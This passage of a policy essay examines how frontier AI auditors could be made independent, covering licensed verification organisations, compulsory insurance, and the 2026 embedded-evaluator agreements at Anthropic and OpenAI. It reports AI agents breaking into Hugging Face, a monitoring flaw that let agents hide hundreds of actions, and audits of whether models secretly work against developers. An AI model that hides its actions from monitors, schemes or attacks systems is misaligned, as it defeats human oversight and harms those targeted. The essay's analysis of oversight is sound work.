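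Someone also has to discover that an IVO was too lenient before a catastrophe reveals it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which would work much like a back-check if another IVO carried it out. But the bill does not require this, and it sets no minimum number of repeat assessments.

Lawsuits would give IVOs almost no further reason to be careful. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed. The one exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO would owe victims nothing, whereas French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for failing to notice the fraud at PIP. Firms might refuse the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them, but a cap on damages would address that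 while keeping careless IVOs liable.

A regulator might hesitate to revoke a bad IVO's licence if no other IVO could take over its clients, as with notified bodies and the Big Four. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed IVOs, which would at least warn Congress of a shortage.

### Whether competition would make IVOs lenient

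Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects developers to prefer IVOs that are quick and cheap and demand no more than the government's minimum. He compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government approval and lost business if they refused to give a high rating. He argues that some customers might even see a lenient IVO as a good sign, because it lets the developer concentrate on features those customers want. They would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

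In the vehicle inspection records, garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, which supports Scholl on the direction of the effect. How far IVOs could lower their standards depends on the licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of an IVO's plan adequate before licensing the IVO. An IVO could not openly offer weaker tests than it had promised, but it could interpret ambiguous results in its client's favour, and the bill's weighing of benefits against risks gives it plenty of room to do so.

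Random assignment would take the choice of IVO away from developers. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. This is a serious problem for regulatory markets, because developers' freedom to choose pushes IVOs both to innovate and to be lenient.

Competition to develop better tests could be separated, to some extent, from competition for clients. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) could compete for licences by showing that their tests find dangerous capabilities planted in a trial model, and a lottery could then assign them to developers. In a trial in Gujarat, auditors became more accurate when they no longer had to compete for clients. But they were measuring pollution with established methods, so the trial provides little evidence about whether assigned auditors would invent new ones.

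The supporters' argument from expertise also conflicts with the need for independence, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work or used to work for the companies that build them. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. If officials interpret this strictly, few qualified people may be left, but if they interpret it loosely, auditors may be judging former colleagues at a company they hope to rejoin.

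Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" about AI from politics. Scholl replies that good evidence on vaccine safety did not keep vaccines out of politics. An IVO would be especially exposed to political dispute, because whether a model's benefits justify its risks is not purely a question of fact.

### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

LawAI's essay argues that developers should not be able to hire their own auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of independent verification organizations (IVOs). A developer would have to buy a policy that compensates people harmed by its models. The insurer would assess the risk before setting the premium, and would lose money if it was too lenient. Joshua Ronen's proposal to replace compulsory financial audits with insurance uses the same reasoning.

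Insurers have a strong incentive to inspect carefully when the possible losses are moderate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a policy pays up to $1 billion and a careful inspection lowers the yearly chance of a full claim from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The inspection saves the insurer an average of $6 million a year, so it is worth buying at $5 million.

If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, the same inspection prevents an average of $600 million in harm each year. But the insurer can still lose no more than $1 billion, so it would not spend more than $6 million on the inspection. Raising the policy limit would help only up to what the insurer could pay before going bankrupt. The insurer's incentive is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, for the largest catastrophes. The insurer also loses nothing when a developer causes harm for which the developer is not legally liable.

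Rare catastrophes are also hard to price. The average yearly payout on a $1 billion policy is $1 million if the yearly chance of a full claim is 0.1 per cent, and $20 million if it is 2 per cent. An insurer would learn little about which chance was right from ten years without a claim, since the probability of that is 99 per cent at the lower risk and 82 per cent at the higher one. Models change so quickly that ten years of records might also describe systems no longer in use.

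A developer could also shop around for an insurer. If several insurers made honest but different estimates of the risk, the most optimistic would offer the lowest premium and win the business. Unlike a lenient auditor, this insurer would eventually lose money by its mistake. But with a 1 per cent yearly risk, it could expect to collect premiums for many decades before a claim, and the managers who wrote the policy might have retired by then.

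Insurers normally manage large risks by spreading them across many clients whose accidents are largely unrelated. There are few frontier developers, and a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses in many places at once. Private insurers might therefore offer only limited cover or none. If the law required more cover than they would sell, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to cover the rest.

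The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear plant operators buy private insurance up to a set amount and share larger losses through an industry pool. The act also caps their total liability. A similar scheme for AI could compensate many victims, but private insurers would still have no money at stake above their own limit.

Insurance would work best for serious accidents that are common enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to cover. It could also work alongside IVOs, with the insurer choosing and paying the IVO, as in Ronen's proposal for financial audits. For harm above the policy limit, the government would still need to set the standard and repeat some of the IVO's work.

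## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices under private contracts, while Congress considers licensing AI auditors. No government keeps a list of approved evaluators, so each developer picks its own and negotiates what they may see and publish. At least one of these evaluators refuses payment, so its case can show how much influence a company keeps over an evaluator it does not pay.

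### From short tests to embedded evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. In its early years it informally tested new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies before release. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the companies gave it some non-public access and free computing credits but made no formal commitment to give it access again. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

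Tests before release are usually short, and the developer may change the product afterwards. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, for example, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Testing a finished model also reveals little about how the company trained it or how staff use unreleased models.

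METR therefore began to examine companies as well as models. It reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its systems, and in its *Progress Report* (2025) it set a goal of assessing the risk of losing control of AI across the industry. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and had found several new vulnerabilities.

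OpenAI allowed a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators did not verify this.

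The same summer, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood investigate how its agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July. The three researchers had two days on site and returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

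The Hugging Face attack increased the pressure on the whole industry. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

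On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and commits companies to less than the September pledges did. A company could keep a promise to use outside evaluators while giving them far less access than an employee has.

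### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic (2026) announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had begun work inside the company. According to Reuters' sources, cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. They said Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

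Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may criticise in public.
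- Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Only METR is in this tier so far.

The first two tiers differ mainly in editorial control, the power to decide what an audit report says and whether it is published. Anthropic has that power over SecureBio's review. It has given up most of that power in METR's case, but can still remove passages.

Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors could leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs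 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This helps readers, who can usually see that a passage is missing but cannot tell whether it held a trade secret or an embarrassing fact.

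Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away. Before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had. The October agreement lets METR publish its findings, but METR cannot order Anthropic to act on them.

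### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's post and the evaluators' own descriptions of the terms, which differ considerably.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, monitoring systems and behaviour the monitors flagged.

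OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not yet chosen.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the monitor's logs or OpenAI formally confirmed the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report the claim itself. The rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives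 OpenAI the most control over information that is unlikely to appear in documents.

METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. METR may set its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. It will receive versions of the model saved during training and records from the systems that monitor it. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

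Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The description supports his view, since finding and fixing faults for the developer, though useful, is closer to consulting than to auditing.

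The table compares the two best-documented agreements with the pilot at OpenAI that summer.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Two people, accompanied on site | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Staff approved by OpenAI |
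| What the company can withhold | Access covers only internal code, documents and some staff | Customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Information that would be technically hard, insecure or commercially harmful to share |
| What the evaluator publishes | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Its own findings, without a veto | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations |
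| Redactions | OpenAI may remove sensitive information | Anthropic may require them in narrow categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | It may not disclose them | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

OpenAI's terms on redactions improved between the summer and November, but its evaluators still have much less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones. An evaluator may therefore avoid proposing someone known for harsh criticism.

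Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap because internal messages are harder to stage for an evaluator than interviews. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Its November terms are better than those of earlier tests but fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

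### Who pays whom

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. But AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units they bill for model use. METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR needs free tokens from a company to test that company's model, much as an inspector needs to use a factory's scales. When METR uses free tokens for other work, they are closer to a subsidy, which the company could withdraw after a critical report. METR could remove this conflict by buying tokens for its general work with donors' money, though it would then have less to spend on staff.

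Anthropic is paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner and a major customer. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

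These ties could either strengthen or weaken Accenture's independence. A big customer can risk annoying its supplier, and losing one contract would not threaten a firm of Accenture's size. But Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so a finding that Anthropic's models are unsafe could hurt Accenture's own sales. American law bars a company's financial auditor from many other kinds of work for the same client because of similar conflicts.

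Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the spirit of this standard, and the free tokens METR receives make it somewhat dependent too.

### Dependence on access

An unpaid evaluator can still lose access if it displeases the company. METR cannot study unreleased models or internal records unless a developer permits it. Dependence on access is an evaluator's reliance on the auditee's continued permission to see its systems, whether or not the auditee pays it. Access also makes METR's reports valuable to donors, researchers and officials, so a developer can damage METR's main work by withdrawing it.

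The repeat-business model applies here with little change. The evaluator fears losing another invitation rather than a fee, and there are very few possible hosts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator does half of its work at each of two companies, and that a harsh report makes its host 20 percentage points less likely to invite it back. The evaluator would expect to lose 10 per cent of its work (0.2 × 0.5). An audit firm with 100 equal clients would expect to lose only 0.2 per cent from the same report (0.2 × 0.01).

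The evaluator may also have an honourable reason to be gentle, such as believing that softening one paragraph now will let it warn the public about a worse danger next year. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues' account of moral seduction suggests that such compromises could grow over time, and someone who makes them to protect the public may find them easier to justify than someone who makes them for money.

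Personal ties add to the pressure. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. As with IVOs, strict rules could leave few qualified people eligible, but METR could at least keep staff with the closest ties to a company off assessments of that company.

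Refusing payment still helps, because an evaluator that needs no fees can turn down a contract with unacceptable terms without laying off staff. Its donors presumably want it to find problems, so a reputation for leniency could cost it donations, whereas the same reputation brings a car-testing garage more customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have also publicly promised to admit evaluators, and Amodei named METR in his pledge. Expelling METR soon after a critical report would attract attention. A company could more easily narrow the next assignment, delay handing over documents or bring in a friendlier evaluator for the most sensitive questions.

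METR has reported unwelcome findings. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks of using AI to automate its own research, and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is good evidence that one critical review did not lead Anthropic to exclude METR, though Anthropic may have tolerated criticism of an argument more readily than it would a finding that a model was unsafe to release.

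### METR's report on Anthropic's pace of development

In November 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with staff. It confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and guessed that much of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI.

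METR cautioned that it might be overstating the effect, because progress might be faster only on tasks with clear instructions. It found no bottleneck at Anthropic, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

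The finding was awkward for Anthropic, partly because Amodei had called for slower development while METR was collecting its evidence. METR had also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a criticism that a captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave out.

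But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety concern. Still, outsiders can't tell from METR's conclusion whether the hidden evidence supports a much higher or much lower figure.

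The report is therefore fairly strong evidence that an unpaid evaluator can publish criticism, but weaker evidence that it can publish everything the public needs. It was also an easier test than it appears, because McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and some investors might welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. McCandlish described the work as separate from the embedded evaluations Anthropic had promised in September, so the report does not show how the new contract will work in a serious dispute.

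### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had been warning about OpenAI's declining ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside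 safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and said the reasons given for the dismissals were a pretext.

OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts.

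The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who see METR's main contact lose his job, but don't learn what he did wrong, may decide it is safest to say little. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

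OpenAI's list of approved interviewees may partly protect staff, because employees on the list know the company has permitted the conversation. But an employee who is not on the list cannot talk confidentially with Apollo about a serious concern, because Apollo must first tell OpenAI. Boeing's delegates, by contrast, have a legal right to contact the FAA directly. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would come closer to that protection.

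### Common standards for evaluators

Every contract so far has depended on what one company was willing to offer one evaluator. Evaluators could cite a common standard when a company offered less, and the standard would also help readers judge how much confidence to place in a report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

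A level would be more informative than the word "embedded", which both companies use for very different arrangements. But it would not make the evaluator independent, because a company could grant excellent access to an evaluator that it pays and can replace.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, deals with this more directly in its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The standard gives evaluators a shared position in negotiations. Without one, a company can look for the evaluator that asks for the least. But no law makes a developer accept AEF-1, and an evaluator that insists on every condition may lose the work to one that does not. The standard also did not settle the details of embedded evaluation, and Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see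 or how they should report it.

Technical tools can protect both the evaluator and the developer in some tests. MINT Research describes methods that let an evaluator test a model without showing the developer the questions, so the developer cannot train the model to pass. Google DeepMind staff think these methods will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Such tools are of little use for interviews or for judging whether managers ignored a warning.

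### Pooled funding and who controls the pool

Anthropic says that, in the long run, developers should not pay for their own evaluations. It would prefer funding from a shared pool or from government, but it is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet, as Stanciuc reported. Raji and colleagues also favour a central fund, while Brundage and colleagues want more research first.

If evaluators were paid from a shared pool, their income would no longer depend on the single company they were judging. They would still depend on the industry as a whole if developers controlled the pool's funding or its board. Suppose five developers each contribute $20 million a year. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the evaluators' findings can leave and cut the budget by a fifth. If the developers also appoint the board, they may favour different evaluators, but they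 all have an interest in choosing ones that won't slow them down.

A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would prevent developers from withholding money. But a government that controlled the levy could apply its own pressure, and the recent turnover on the PCAOB's board shows that legally secure funding does not guarantee stable leadership. An independent board with long, staggered terms would be harder for industry or government to capture, but someone would still have to appoint its first members.

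The pool would also need the power to assign evaluators. If it only paid whichever evaluator a developer chose, developers could still choose lenient ones.

Even with a well-run funding pool, evaluators would still depend on the companies for access. METR already takes no fees, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what it can access. For METR, pooled money would mainly pay for more staff and for tokens that it now gets free. To be independent of the companies, METR would also need a right to enter, to interview employees in private and to keep its access after reporting unfavorable findings. A law could grant that right, or a contract could guarantee access for a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short.
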